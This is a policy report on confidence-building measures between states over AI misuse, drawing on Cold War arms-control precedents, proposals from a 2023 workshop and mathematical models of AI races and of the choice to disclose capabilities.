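Few measures do well on all four questions, and they don't always need to. A hotline is for two governments that want to avoid a war but have misunderstood each other, so the question about hostile plans matters less than whether someone will answer the phone. It does nothing to hinder a government that wants a war. But a measure meant to reassure a rival about a state's intentions fails if a hostile state could comply with it just as easily.

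A small survey suggests that governments know politically easy measures achieve less. In May 2024, UNIDIR asked delegates from a selected group of states to score possible AI measures from 1 to 4 for political acceptability and for impact. The most acceptable measure, a promise by states without a national AI strategy to write one, scored 3.7 for acceptability and 3.3 for impact. Agreements on specific high-risk uses of AI, which might include a promise to refrain from some of them, scored highest for impact, at 3.6, but 3.2 for acceptability. The differences are small and the states do not represent the whole UN, so the survey is only weak evidence. Puscas interprets the lower acceptability as reluctance to make a political commitment.

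### Three older agreements

AI researchers cite the 1972 Incidents at Sea agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union more favourably than any other precedent. The two navies had been following and harassing each other's ships, and a collision could have started a fight that neither government wanted. Negotiations began in 1967. According to CNAS, the agreement regulated dangerous manoeuvres and harassment, set up ways to communicate the presence of submarines and the movements of surface ships, and provided for regular consultation. It also barred captains from practising attacks by aiming weapons at the other side's ships. Officers from the two navies met every year to go through complaints.

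The agreement does well on the questions above. A captain can see whether another ship keeps its distance, and a navy that wants to intimidate its rival must either stop or break the rule in plain view. The annual meetings continued after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979, when much else between the two countries broke down.

It is harder to establish how much safer the agreement made the sea. CNAS writes only of its "perceived success" in reducing the risk of escalation. The rules were better at restraining reckless captains than captains following government orders. In February 1988, for example, Soviet warships deliberately bumped two American ships in the Black Sea in a dispute over the right to sail close to the Soviet coast.

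Later agreements with similar aims have done worse. The United States and China signed one on maritime consultation in 1998 and another on encounters at sea and in the air in 2014, yet CNAS reports that incidents continued. Border agreements between India and China have had more mixed results. They did not prevent fighting in the Himalayas in 2020, but both sides generally avoided firearms, in keeping with agreements from 1996 and 2005. CNAS thinks this probably reduced deaths.

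Horowitz and Scharre would extend the naval model to an agreement on autonomous systems, and *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* proposes adapting it into a forum for sharing information about military systems that use machine learning. In February 2020 Zhou Bo, a senior colonel in China's People's Liberation Army, cited the 1972 agreement in arguing for measures with the United States that would cover military AI. The naval model suits drones and robot ships, which other forces can watch, but it suits AI misuse less well because the victim of a cyberattack may see the damage without knowing who caused it or whether they used AI.

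The Vienna Document was far more ambitious. It grew out of the Helsinki conference of 1975, where 35 states agreed to voluntary notification and observation of major military activities and to exchanges of information about them. In 1986 the Stockholm Document added provisions that states could verify through on-site inspections. The first Vienna Document, in 1990, kept the inspections and added annual exchanges of military information. The system came to cover the 57 states of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE).

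Its 1999 version also limited each state to one military exercise with more than 40,000 troops or 900 battle tanks in any three years, and six a year with more than 13,000 troops or 300 tanks. This constrained states with hostile plans, because an army preparing an invasion needs to gather a large force and would have to announce it, admit inspectors to it or break the rules.

The document worked best when its members had little reason to attack each other. The compliance chapter in a SIPRI study of the European measures is largely about crises, including the Balkans in 1991–92, the two wars in Chechnya, and Kosovo in 1999. The worst failure came in February 2022, when Ukraine used the document's procedure for unusual military activity to demand an explanation of the Russian forces near its border. Russia did not give one, and invaded that month.

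Russia's refusal to answer was public and gave other governments some evidence of its intentions, so on a generous reading the Vienna Document still did part of its job. But American officials had already been warning of an invasion for weeks on the basis of intelligence, and the refusal mostly confirmed what they believed. By then the document could not reassure Ukraine or slow Russia down.

The declarations under the Biological Weapons Convention most closely resemble AI disclosures, because they cover laboratories whose work may be harmless or dangerous depending on its purpose. Each year members are supposed to submit forms about their research centres and biodefence programmes, unusual outbreaks of disease, relevant laws, past weapons programmes and vaccine factories. The treaty has no inspectors to check the answers.

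In the early 2020s, roughly half of the members submitted the forms in a typical year. Puscas calls participation "rather scant and inconsistent". Some governments lack trained staff, but the UNIDIR experts she consulted saw unwillingness as the bigger and more persistent problem. The submitted forms can also be unreliable. A government may report no major change even though its biotechnology industry has advanced a great deal, or it may send wrong information because it ran short of time or its agencies failed to coordinate. Experts have also complained that the questions on the forms are not keeping up with the science.

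The convention's members also had to deal with deliberate lies, which are worse. A state with a secret weapons programme could complete the declarations about as easily as one without. The Soviet Union kept a large offensive biological weapons programme after it joined the treaty, and Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged this only in 1992. The declarations began in the 1980s, while the programme was running, and did not expose it.

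An annual declaration of AI capabilities would have most of these weaknesses, and some would be worse, partly because an AI model, unlike a laboratory, has no fixed address. A form written in January to ask about the most dangerous models might not cover those released in June. A government could also tick "no major change" because the officials filling in the form had not seen the latest test results. Its rival would have to guess whether the wrong answer was a mistake or a lie.

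### The 2023 workshop's proposals

The workshop's participants came from AI companies, universities and think tanks, with some from government. They listed practical ideas and were candid about their limits. The table applies the four questions to each idea and shows who would have to act.

| Proposal | Tells the rival something new? | Can the rival observe it? | Harder with hostile plans? | Survives a bad year? | Who acts |
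|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotlines | Yes, in a crisis | Yes, someone answers or doesn't | No | Doubtful | Governments |
| Incident sharing | Yes, if it goes beyond press reports | Only what the sender includes | Slightly, since there is more to hide | Doubtful | Governments and companies |
| Model and system cards | Some test results | Partly, if the model is public | No | Probably | Companies |
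| Provenance marks | Only where content came from | Yes, on marked content | Slightly, if states mark their own content | Probably | Mostly companies |
| Joint red teaming | Yes | Yes, for those taking part | Slightly, though a state can hold back its best models | Unlikely | Governments and companies |
| Table-top exercises | Yes, about procedures | Yes, for those taking part | No | Unofficial ones may | Governments and outside experts |
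| Shared datasets and evaluations | Yes, about methods | Yes, recipients can try them | No | Probably, if already public | Mostly companies |

The answer to the question about hostile plans is not a clear yes for any of the proposals, partly because the workshop chose to leave constraints out of its categories. The proposed measures can help two governments avoid a mistake if both are cautious, but they can't show that either one is.

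Hotlines have the longest history. The United States and the Soviet Union set one up in 1963 and used it during the Arab–Israeli wars of 1967 and 1973. But in February 2023, after a Chinese balloon crossed the United States, the Chinese military refused a call from the American defence secretary, Lloyd Austin. Shoker and colleagues report several explanations from researchers. One was that the Chinese military thought such measures made brazen American behaviour seem normal. Another was that Chinese officers want above all to avoid being blamed for a mistake or having to report one to their leaders. Better telephone equipment would solve neither problem, and the AI incident channel that Washington and Beijing agreed to create in September 2026 will have to deal with both.

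Incident sharing would give governments information they lack, provided they agreed on what to report. The workshop distinguished a new and dangerous capability, such as the ability to design a harmful biochemical agent, from large-scale misuse of a known capability, such as a disinformation campaign. Participants could not settle which of these should count as an incident, why anyone would join, or how to keep reports accurate while protecting users' privacy and companies' secrets. They noted that other industries handle the last problem with anonymous data, trusted third parties and confidentiality agreements.

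Practice since then has developed mostly inside countries. A California law passed in September 2025 requires large developers to report serious safety incidents to the state. The reports help the American authorities, but Beijing learns nothing from them unless somebody passes the information on. Security warnings between the United States and China can easily turn into accusations. Xiao recounts that China's national vulnerability database announced what it described as a backdoor in Anthropic's Claude, after which the Chinese company Alibaba banned its staff from using the model. Publishing the finding this way reassured no one, whether or not it was correct. Xiao lists vulnerability notification among the subjects the two governments could usefully communicate about.

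In a system card, a developer describes a model's intended uses, limitations and red-teaming results. No one outside the company needs access to the model, so system cards are easy to publish and hard to check. Shoker and colleagues point out that they often describe a base model, while the public can use only a version the company has trained further. They also warn that adversaries may have reasons to exaggerate or understate what their models can do. A system card is therefore a disclosure by a company, and it becomes a confidence-building measure between states only if a government takes some responsibility for it, for example by confirming to another government that its own testers got similar results.

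Provenance marks record where content came from. A company can attach a cryptographic record to an image, or embed a watermark that software can detect. These marks address the danger of fakes like the March 2022 video that appeared to show President Zelenskyy telling Ukrainian soldiers to surrender. But people can remove some image watermarks by compressing the file, and they can add false ones to authentic content. States that value deniability also have a reason not to mark their own propaganda.

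Chinese rules in force since September 2025 require online services to label AI-generated content visibly and in the file's data. Xiao would like China and the United States to make their marking technologies compatible, which would help platforms catch fraud across borders. A much smaller step might do more for confidence between governments. Each could promise to mark all of its own official videos and statements, so that an unmarked order to attack would look suspicious. Shoker and colleagues note that a state could make such a commitment alone.

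Joint red teaming and table-top exercises bring people from different countries together. In a table-top exercise, they talk through an imagined crisis. The workshop's best example of a large exercise was Locked Shields, a cyber exercise that attracted more than 2,000 experts from 32 countries in 2022. However, a NATO centre hosted it, so it only shows what friendly states can do. According to the proceedings, even simulations can be difficult to organise where trust is low.

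Companies have gone further than rival governments. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models and published what they found. The two firms compete fiercely, but they share a legal system and neither expects a war with the other. According to Scott Bessent in November 2026, the American and Chinese governments only expected to exchange best practices for testing. It is harder to say whether joint tests could prove a government's claims about its models. A table-top exercise is less demanding because nobody has to provide a model. The UN's working group on cybersecurity has recommended such exercises so that officials can practise using a global directory of contact points. American and Chinese officials could use the same format to learn whom to call about an AI incident.

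Shared datasets and evaluations would let developers use the same tests. A company might share a set of dangerous questions about chemistry or biology, for example, so that others could check whether their models refuse to answer. The workshop considered this fairly low-risk when the information is already public, though American export rules restrict some material even then. The tests cover only dangers that somebody has already identified. Even when two companies use the same test, their governments learn nothing from it about each other's secret models.

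The proceedings also discuss having a state publish its procedures instead of describing a model. It could disclose how it tests AI systems, which capabilities require special approval and who gives it. This reveals few technical secrets. The idea is not on the workshop's headline list, but it may suit governments better than most of those that are. CNAS makes a similar suggestion for military AI but notes a drawback: a rival that learns to test its systems properly will have fewer accidents but also better weapons. The same is true of best practices for testing civilian models, although the benefit to both sides is easier to see there.

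Most of the list needs companies to act, and system cards, provenance marks and shared evaluations are mainly forms of company transparency. This may partly reflect who was involved, since OpenAI hosted the workshop and the authors included staff from Anthropic, Microsoft and Hugging Face. A better explanation is that companies build most of the models. Puscas describes a precedent in outer space, where official efforts stalled and commercial operators began to define best practices themselves to protect their investments. She calls these "unofficial CBMs". They may make space safer, but an operator cannot promise what its government will do.

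Seen from 2026, the workshop's biggest gap is cyberattacks, which its organisers deliberately left out because other forums were already working on them. Those forums have produced measures that would fit AI quite easily. The OSCE's 2016 list includes national contact points, consultations to prevent misunderstandings, and responsible reporting of vulnerabilities and the available remedies. A government that used an AI model to find a vulnerability could report it under rules like these without saying much about the model. It is less clear how far states follow such rules. The European think tank interface has been mapping what they do across several regional organisations and the UN, and distinguishes measures that states actively apply from those that rely on implicit actions.

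### Whether trust has to come first

Critics object that these measures work only between states that already trust each other, and a good deal of evidence supports them. The Vienna Document failed when Europe most needed it, and the Chinese military did not answer the phone during the balloon crisis. CNAS concedes that military dialogues are hardest when both sides lack trust and need them most. Xiao, who wants the US–China talks to succeed, thinks meaningful progress depends on a minimum of mutual confidence.

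Yet the most famous measures were agreements between enemies. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline less than a year after the Cuban Missile Crisis and signed the naval agreement while they were aiming thousands of nuclear weapons at each other. Diplomats at UNIDIR's 2024 workshop also observed that such measures have commonly been agreed between adversaries. Both Cold War governments feared starting a nuclear war by accident, and that fear was enough to make an agreement worth keeping even with a government they disliked.

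CNAS also concludes that confidence-building measures rely on shared interests, and it finds that the United States, China and Russia do not clearly have any in cyberspace. Each uses cyber operations against the others and wants to go on doing so. For talks on AI misuse, a lack of shared interests is a more serious problem than a general lack of trust. The United States and China probably share an interest in keeping AI-designed pathogens away from terrorists, and in not mistaking a runaway AI agent for an attack. It is much less clear that they share an interest in limiting AI-assisted spying. Measures on the first two subjects have a reasonable chance of lasting, but one on spying would probably break down, as the 2015 pledge on commercial cyber theft did.

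Xiao's proposal fits this fairly well. She would start with designated emergency contact points in the relevant agencies, which could later grow into a more formal system. Contact points require very little trust, because each side can set them up without believing the other's claims.

Another objection is that confidence-building measures take the place of real limits. A government that does not want a treaty can offer one dialogue after another and present them as progress. This argument has run for years in the UN talks on autonomous weapons. Pakistan, the Non-Aligned Movement and a group of ten states that includes Argentina, Nigeria and the Philippines have insisted that such measures must not replace binding law. Russia has discussed them without linking them to a treaty, and Türkiye has asked for them to come first. Puscas observes that states' positions on these measures tend to match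 what they already wanted from the talks. That is a reason to be a little suspicious of every state's position, including those of the states that demand a treaty, some of which have few autonomous weapons to give up.

Defenders reply that a modest measure can lead to a stricter one. The UN Secretary-General's 2018 disarmament agenda described voluntary measures as a possible baseline for legally binding ones. *Lessons from the EU on Confidence-Building Measures Around Artificial Intelligence* (Romansky, 2025) presents them as a way forward while global talks on military AI are deadlocked. European history offers some support, since the voluntary notifications of 1975 led to verifiable rules with on-site inspections in 1986 and to annual exchanges of military information in 1990. But the Cold War was ending during those years, so it is hard to know how much the measures improved relations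 and how much they benefited from the improvement.

The autonomous weapons talks suggest the opposite. In 2019 the participating states adopted eleven guiding principles with no legal force, and in 2024 they still disagreed about whether to have a treaty. The principles may have reduced the pressure for a treaty, or they may have been all that anyone could get because the powerful states would have refused a treaty anyway. The second explanation seems more likely, because the states that resisted binding rules did so openly.

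The number of countries that sign is a poor guide to progress in either case. Sixty have endorsed the American-led Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy, a statement of shared norms. A promise that sixty governments can accept may require few of them to change anything. Delegates who worry about substitution could ask for something specific in return for a voluntary measure, such as a date by which both governments will review it and decide whether to make it stricter. A government that only wants to delay would find that harder to accept than another round of talks.

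## Deciding whether to disclose a capability

Most confidence-building measures require at least one government to reveal something. A government that knows what its country's best AI models can do must therefore decide whether to tell a rival. It can disclose everything, disclose part of it, or say nothing. The best choice depends on what the rival already believes and what it could do with the information.

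Political scientists have studied this choice mainly in the case of secret weapons and, more recently, through mathematical models of technology races. Their work explains much about how a rival state will react, but less about criminals and terrorists, who are the main reason for talks on AI misuse.

### What a government gains by telling

Governments that know little about a rival often plan for the worst. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) recounts how the US Air Force believed in the 1950s that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles and would have hundreds as early as 1959. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged this belief by boasting that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". By 1961, when Washington learned the truth, the United States had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union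 had 4. It still built more than 1,000 by 1965.

An honest Soviet missile count might have prevented some of that build-up. Similarly, if China has no secret AGI programme, as its official strategy implies, and Washington spends heavily to beat one, Chinese disclosure could prevent some of that spending. But admitting to having only four missiles would also have shown the United States how weak the Soviet Union was, which is presumably why Khrushchev boasted instead.

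Disclosure can also deter attacks. *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017) takes its title from the film *Dr. Strangelove*, in which the Soviet Union builds a device that will destroy all life if anyone attacks the country, but hasn't yet told the Americans, so the device can't deter them. Similarly, a government that could quickly trace AI-assisted attacks to the people behind them would discourage more attacks if its rivals knew it could do this.

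For talks on misuse, the most important benefit of disclosure is that a warned rival can repair its software before criminals attack it. The government giving the warning benefits too, because an attack on a foreign bank or supplier can easily spread to companies in its own country. Green and Long treat a rival's countermeasures as a drawback of disclosure. That makes sense for a weapon, but when the danger comes from criminals, a government discloses the capability so that its rival will take countermeasures.

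### What it risks

Some capabilities stop working once the other side knows about them. In the 1960s the US Navy was very good at tracking Soviet missile submarines, and American leaders kept this secret for fear that the Soviets would make their submarines quieter. A spy ring then told the Soviets, who responded. Green and Long write that the United States took years to recover some of the lost ability. Cyber capabilities have the same weakness, because an opponent who learns of a flaw in its software can fix it.

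A disclosure may also spur a close rival. President Eisenhower had given the American satellite programme a low priority until the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957. He then revived it, and the first American satellite reached orbit less than four months later. In AI, a company or ministry that learns a rival's model can do something new no longer has to wonder whether the research is worth funding. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that even a demonstration that something is possible can increase competition.

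Green and Long propose that, before revealing a secret capability, officials consider whether they have another way to do the same job and how easily the adversary could respond. They illustrate one extreme with CANOPY WING, an alleged American programme of the early 1980s to disrupt Soviet military command, known from East German intelligence sources. It was hard to replace, and the Soviets could apparently fix the weaknesses it exploited fairly cheaply, so both considerations favoured keeping it secret.

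At the other extreme, the Reagan administration revealed in 1983 that it had intercepted Soviet air defence communications, to show that Moscow was lying about how it had shot down a Korean airliner. The United States had other ways of listening, and the Soviet air defence forces were likely to resist an expensive overhaul of their procedures. *Conceal or Reveal?* (Green and Long, 2019) generalises from the Cold War contest over submarines and concludes that states are more likely to reveal a capability when they could duplicate it and when the adversary might not manage to counter it.

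An AI model that finds software flaws is hard to classify under this scheme. Each flaw is easy to counter, since the software's owner can repair it in days or weeks. The general ability to find flaws is much harder to counter, because no rival can repair all its software at once. A government that wants to deter could therefore reveal the ability and hide the particular flaws. If it wants to help others defend themselves, it should report the flaws and say little about the model.

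Secrecy loses value as an AI capability spreads, and it causes problems even while it lasts. Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, a review of the 2019 article, points out that people who cannot practise with a secret weapon under realistic conditions will use it badly. Green and Long describe American war games in which players without the right clearance had to take on trust secret capabilities that one organiser called "magic pixie dust". Diplomats could be in the same position. Officials negotiating with China cannot judge what to offer, or how much to trust a Chinese statement, if they are not among the few who know what a new model can do.

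### Why proof can be dangerous

A rival may want evidence for what it hears, and supplying that evidence creates risks. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, note that two states could limit their weapons, save a great deal of money and be no less secure, yet they seldom agree to do so. The usual explanation is that states fear cheating. A state can prove that it isn't cheating by letting inspectors in, but Coe and Vaynman argue that states refuse because inspectors learn too much.

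In their model, one state could arm in secret, and the other could respond by attacking or by building weapons of its own. Any deal between them has to satisfy both sides:

- The monitoring has to be good enough to catch cheating quickly, or the state that might arm will be tempted to cheat.
- The monitoring must not reveal so much that the other state would gain more by exploiting the information than by keeping the deal.

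More openness helps a state show that it is complying with a deal, but it can also endanger that state. If satellites and spies can do the monitoring from outside, the two states can agree without inspections. If they can't, a deal requires a level of openness that reassures one side without endangering the other. In the model, states whose inspections revealed nothing else of military value could always reach a deal, however tempting it was to cheat.

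Iraq is the most troubling example, because it had little to hide but could not safely show this. It had suspended its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes by 1996, but it still obstructed the most intrusive inspections. According to Coe and Vaynman, Saddam Hussein's government believed the United States would use the inspections to help overthrow it. The United States never got enough access to be sure the programmes had ended, and it invaded in 2003. Its suspicions had some basis, since Iraq had hidden weapons work before and planned to resume it once sanctions were lifted.

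Britain faced a milder version of the problem between the world wars. It resisted inspections that might expose the weakness of its forces. France refused to limit its arms without inspections because it needed to be sure that Germany remained weaker. The most successful agreements of the period covered large warships, which spies could count without anyone's permission. The three cases in the article, including the Cold War, account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries. That shows how important these rivalries were, but not that the fear of inspections caused all the spending.

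AI has few of the features that make monitoring safe. Coe and Vaynman expect inspections to be more intrusive when a capability is small, quick to produce or similar to something civilian. A trained model is easy to copy, and the same model may help both a bank's programmers and a military hacking unit. *Dual Use Deception* separates two parts of this problem, both of which are hard for frontier AI. States need more monitoring when they cannot easily tell military technology from civilian technology, and disclosure harms them more when the technology is closely tied to the rest of their economy and armed forces.

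To prove that a model lacks a dangerous skill, a government might have to let foreign experts test it without safeguards, or inspect the data centre where a company trained it. The experts could learn how the company builds its models, and their government may want that information. But Coe and Vaynman think inspections are less risky at civilian sites that play no part in national security, and private companies own many of the relevant sites. This advantage will shrink if armed forces come to rely on the same companies.

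Coe and Vaynman study agreements to limit weapons, but a government can describe a model without limiting anything or admitting inspectors. Its rival then has to trust that description. Domestic politics can also change how much openness a state accepts. In a later book, Vaynman argues that leadership changes and social unrest make adversaries less certain about each other, which can lead them to accept light monitoring in some cases and intensive verification in others.

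### A model of two states in a race

Emery-Xu and colleagues use a mathematical model to ask whether rivals take fewer risks when each knows how capable the other is. Two states race to build a powerful and dangerous technology, such as advanced AI:

1. Each state begins with a research capability, *x*, which it can't change during the race. Every value between zero and a maximum, μ, is equally likely.
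2. Each state chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 and 1. Safety work takes resources away from the race, so the state's performance is *k = x − s*.
3. Better performance makes winning more likely. State 1 wins with probability *P₁ = e^(mk₁) / (e^(mk₁) + e^(mk₂))*. The number *m* is the race's decisiveness. When it is zero, the winner is a matter of luck. As it grows, even a tiny lead in performance almost guarantees victory.
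4. The winner puts the technology to use. This succeeds with probability *s*. Otherwise it causes a disaster that harms both states equally.

A state values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0 and its rival's safe victory at 1 − η, where η is enmity, or how much the state minds losing. When η is close to 0, a state hardly cares who wins, and when η is 1, a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster. State 1's expected payoff is therefore *s₁P₁ + (1 − η)s₂P₂*.

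The payoffs show how two equal rivals behave once each knows the other's capability. The numbers in this example are this report's own arithmetic from those payoffs and do not come from the article. Each of the equal rivals wins half the time, so a little more safety raises a state's payoff at a rate of 1/2. But it also lowers the state's chance of winning at a rate of *m*/4, and each lost victory costs it η*s*, the difference between winning and losing. The two effects balance when *s = 2/(mη)*, up to the maximum of 1. With enmity at 0.5, the results are:

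| Decisiveness (*m*) | Gap in capability | Leader's safety | Laggard's safety | Leader's chance of winning | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 0% |
| 8 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 50% |
| 16 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 50% | 75% |
| 8 | 0.5 | 0.96 | 0.63 | 80% | 11% |
| 8 | 1 | 1 | 0.63 | 99.3% | 0.25% |

A gap of 1 is very large in this model. A laggard that gave up safety entirely would only draw level with a leader that took every precaution, so the leader can be careful. The laggard still skips some precautions, but it wins so rarely that this adds little risk.

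Publishing capabilities can thus make a race safer or more dangerous, because two states that discover a wide gap will relax, while two that discover they are level will race harder. Emery-Xu and colleagues calculated the average risk across all possible pairs of capabilities to find out which effect is stronger. With high enmity (η = 0.9) and capabilities of up to 1.44, public knowledge made the race safer when decisiveness was below about 6 and more dangerous above that.

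### When each state knows only its own strength

The same article covers the more realistic case in which each state knows its own capability but not its rival's. Stronger states then choose more safety because they are probably ahead, while weak states cut corners on safety because they are probably behind. The worst outcomes occur when both states are weak and neither realises that the other is too. The American missile build-up fits this fairly well, since the United States thought it was behind when it was ahead.

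A calculation from the article's formulas shows that learning a rival's capability can either lower or raise the level of safety a state chooses. Suppose that the better performer always wins and that enmity is 0.5. A state with a capability of 1.2 chooses a safety level of 0.8 if it knows nothing about its rival's capability. If it learns that the rival's capability equals its own, its safety level falls to zero. If it learns that the rival's capability is 0.6 lower, its safety level rises to 1.

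As decisiveness falls and luck plays a larger part in who wins, openness becomes safer than secrecy. States that know their capabilities are equal become much more careful, because sacrificing a little safety no longer makes victory nearly certain. States that don't know each other's capabilities change their behaviour more slowly.

The article makes a weaker claim for secrecy than the reversal might suggest. At the values it uses, the formulas give a disaster risk of about 49% with or without secrecy when the better performer is certain to win. Openness is clearly worse only when decisiveness is high but luck still affects the outcome. The article also gives a condition under which openness is worse even when the better performer is certain to win, but it requires capabilities to range up to about 2.84, nearly twice the range in the main example.

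Emery-Xu and colleagues also find that states are at least as safe when they don't even know their own capability, because a state that could equally well be ahead or behind has little reason to gamble. In their model, a state learns only its place in the race from a test. Real tests also reveal dangers that developers can fix, so the finding doesn't show that states should avoid testing AI models.

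The model builds on *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), in which several teams race to build the first AI and the team with the best performance always wins. That paper surprisingly concluded that the race becomes more dangerous when teams know more about one another. More teams and more enmity could also add to the danger. Emery-Xu and colleagues reproduce the older model as the special case of unlimited decisiveness, and show that its conclusion about information need not hold when luck matters. Much of the disagreement between the two papers therefore depends on how predictable AI research is.

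Nobody has measured how decisive a small lead in AI would be. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that decisiveness is low early in a field's development and high when a new technology improves on an existing one. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for an atomic bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed enough for the American government to forecast when it would have a bomb, and it sharply increased spending. Frontier AI looks more like the later stage in that developers often improve models by extending methods that already work. But a small lead may not be very decisive if a rival can copy the winning model.

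*Intelligence Rising*, a game in which players represent governments and AI companies, provides some evidence for the second possibility. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on the experience of facilitators who ran 43 games between 2020 and 2024. Teams often reached the most powerful form of AI at the same time, so there was no single winner. However, this result partly reflects the game's rules, and the facilitators were summarising their own recollections.

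The historical evidence for the race model is also fairly thin. Emery-Xu and colleagues match four cases to its predictions. Besides the missile build-up and Sputnik, they cite the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which weaker states mostly gave up a race they knew they would lose, and South Africa's secret nuclear programme, which did not set off a wider race. The South African case is not very convincing. They class the country as close to a capable leader, but it was nowhere near the two superpowers, and its secrecy may have done more to avoid sanctions than to avoid a race. The four cases cannot test the model, because Emery-Xu and colleagues chose them to illustrate it.

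### How far this applies to AI misuse

States in the model know either each other's true capabilities or nothing, so they never have to decide whether to believe a statement. Real announcements can be misleading, as Khrushchev's boast was, and governments may also have subtler reasons to mislead. Mahnken's *Selective Disclosure* describes how a state can reveal part of a capability to make competitors waste money on defences against it. In the games that Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe, deception was common even after players had agreed to slow down and concentrate on safety. The article's case for openness therefore applies only to disclosures that the rival can believe, and making a disclosure believable is itself hard.

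In the model, each state's capability is also fixed before the race. Emery-Xu and colleagues justify this by arguing that such races are short, but a disclosure about AI may make the rival more capable by showing it which research to pursue. They mention that spying probably brought the Soviet atomic bomb forward by a year or two. A gap wide enough to make openness safe on the day of the announcement could be much narrower a year later.

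A narrower gap can sometimes be safer. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, another study of technology races, finds that a laggard fairly close behind a bitter enemy may gamble on an unsafe technology to get ahead. If the laggard catches up, the shared risk falls because it no longer needs to gamble. The study and the race model differ in how they treat the choice to use a technology before making it safe, so neither result refutes the other. Still, a government can't assume that keeping its rival behind will keep everyone safe.

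The most important difference is the source of the harm. In the model, a disaster happens because a state rushed its own technology into use. In a case of misuse, a criminal group uses an AI system that works properly to attack a power grid. The race can still make this more likely, since hurried companies may neglect safeguards or protection against theft. The model also leaves out a large benefit of disclosure, which is that a warned rival can repair its power grid whether or not it slows down. It omits a cost as well, because the people who leak or steal the warning may include the people it was about.

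In an extension of the model that fits misuse more closely, the loser's safety choices also affect the risk of disaster. Both states then take less care, because each receives only part of the benefit of its own precautions. A country that is behind in the AI race can still release a model that helps terrorists everywhere, however good its rival's safeguards are. The leader therefore has a reason to help that country with safety even while competing with it.

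### Knowledge in return for restraint

A leader could also share what it knows in exchange for restraint. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager) models a bargain in which the laggard gives up one dangerous kind of technology and the leader shares other technical discoveries in return. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose members can get help with civilian nuclear power. The Non-Proliferation Treaty is based on a similar exchange.

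If the leader simply paid the laggard, it could stop once the laggard had fallen too far behind to object. Shared knowledge is harder to take back, and it keeps the laggard capable enough to resume the race if the leader breaks its promise. That threat gives the leader a reason to keep sharing. Stafford and Trager find that such a bargain can work even if neither side can monitor the other perfectly.

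When the rewards for coming first are high, the bargain between leader and laggard works only if the gap between them is neither too large nor too small. A laggard that has nearly caught up would probably rather try to win, while one that is far behind poses so little threat that the leader has no strong reason to share anything with it. A government therefore needs a decent estimate of the gap to make a sensible offer, and both sides have to disclose something for it to get one.

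This probably would not work between the United States and China, since Washington refused in 2024 to cooperate on frontier research. With AI, it is also hard to separate the knowledge a leading country can share from the technology a lagging one should avoid. A reactor design helps a country generate electricity without giving it a finished bomb, but a better way to train a medical model may also help train one that designs pathogens.

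Safety knowledge is more promising to share, since the leader gains if its rival's models are harder to misuse. *Safety Not Guaranteed* warns of a side effect that economists call risk compensation. If states are holding back from the riskiest technologies, making those technologies safer may encourage states to use them, which could cancel some or all of the improvement. Better tests for misuse would still be worth sharing in most cases, because companies are already releasing powerful models. Risk compensation is a stronger reason not to help a rival perfect a system that it has so far been afraid to use.

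### When to tell, tell part or say nothing

A government should usually tell its rival about a capability that criminals or terrorists may soon have and that the rival can defend against. The case for disclosure is stronger if the capability is no longer unique, since secrecy then protects very little, or if the rival is badly overestimating what the government can do. It is also stronger if both sides know that one is far ahead. In the race models, full disclosure is much safer in that situation than between equals, as long as it doesn't close the gap.

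Partial disclosure suits a capability that a rival should know exists, but whose details would help the rival copy or counter it. The United States did something like this with stealth aircraft in the 1980s. According to Green and Long, it let the Soviets learn that stealth worked while apparently feeding them false information about how it worked. A 1988 CIA assessment found no evidence of a Soviet countermeasure.

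That is a poor example for officials who have to meet the same delegation again. If the Chinese side discovered one false technical detail in an American warning, it would doubt the rest, including the part that could protect its hospitals. Holmes suggests that a state can reveal what it can do and withhold the technical data, which requires no lies. For AI, this could mean confirming that a model can attack a certain kind of industrial system without revealing how the developers trained it.

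Keeping a capability secret makes most sense when it is unique, easy to counter and unlikely to be acquired by others soon, and when the rival is close behind in a race that a small lead could decide. For example, a state might have a way to detect a rival state's hidden AI-assisted intrusions, but the rival's hackers could evade detection once they knew how the method worked. Announcing the method would help few potential victims and could destroy its value.

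The hardest decision is what to tell a close rival that is also exposed to an attack by criminals. Fully describing the model could intensify the AI race, but saying nothing would leave civilians in danger. The best compromise is often to report the flaws that need fixing without revealing the method used to find them. The rival may guess that an AI model found them, and if it receives enough reports at once, it will probably be right. A government may have to accept this, because otherwise the flaws will stay open until someone else's model finds them.

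Silence also works only while the capability stays secret. Theft of models and research secrets was one of the most common events in the *Intelligence Rising* games, and *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* warns that spying tends to shrink the leader's advantage and make competitors more hostile to each other. A government that keeps quiet should therefore decide in advance what would make it reconsider, such as a theft from the developer, a rival company's release of a similar model or the first sign that criminals have one.

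## Choosing what to disclose

A government that chooses partial disclosure still has to decide what to share. It could tell a rival that it worries about AI-assisted attacks on power grids, or it could hand over a model that can carry them out. There are several options in between, and some help the rival defend itself without teaching it much else.

### From worries to weights

The table lists eight things a government could share about a dangerous capability, roughly from least to most revealing. A threshold here means a level of ability at which a government or developer has promised to act, for example by delaying a release.

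| What the government shares | What the recipient gains for defence | What it gains for attack or catching up | Who must consent |
|---|---|---|---|
| The risks it worries about | An idea of where to look | A hint about what the sender's models can do | The government |
| How it tests for them, in general terms | A procedure it can copy | Little | The government's testers, and any company whose procedure they describe |
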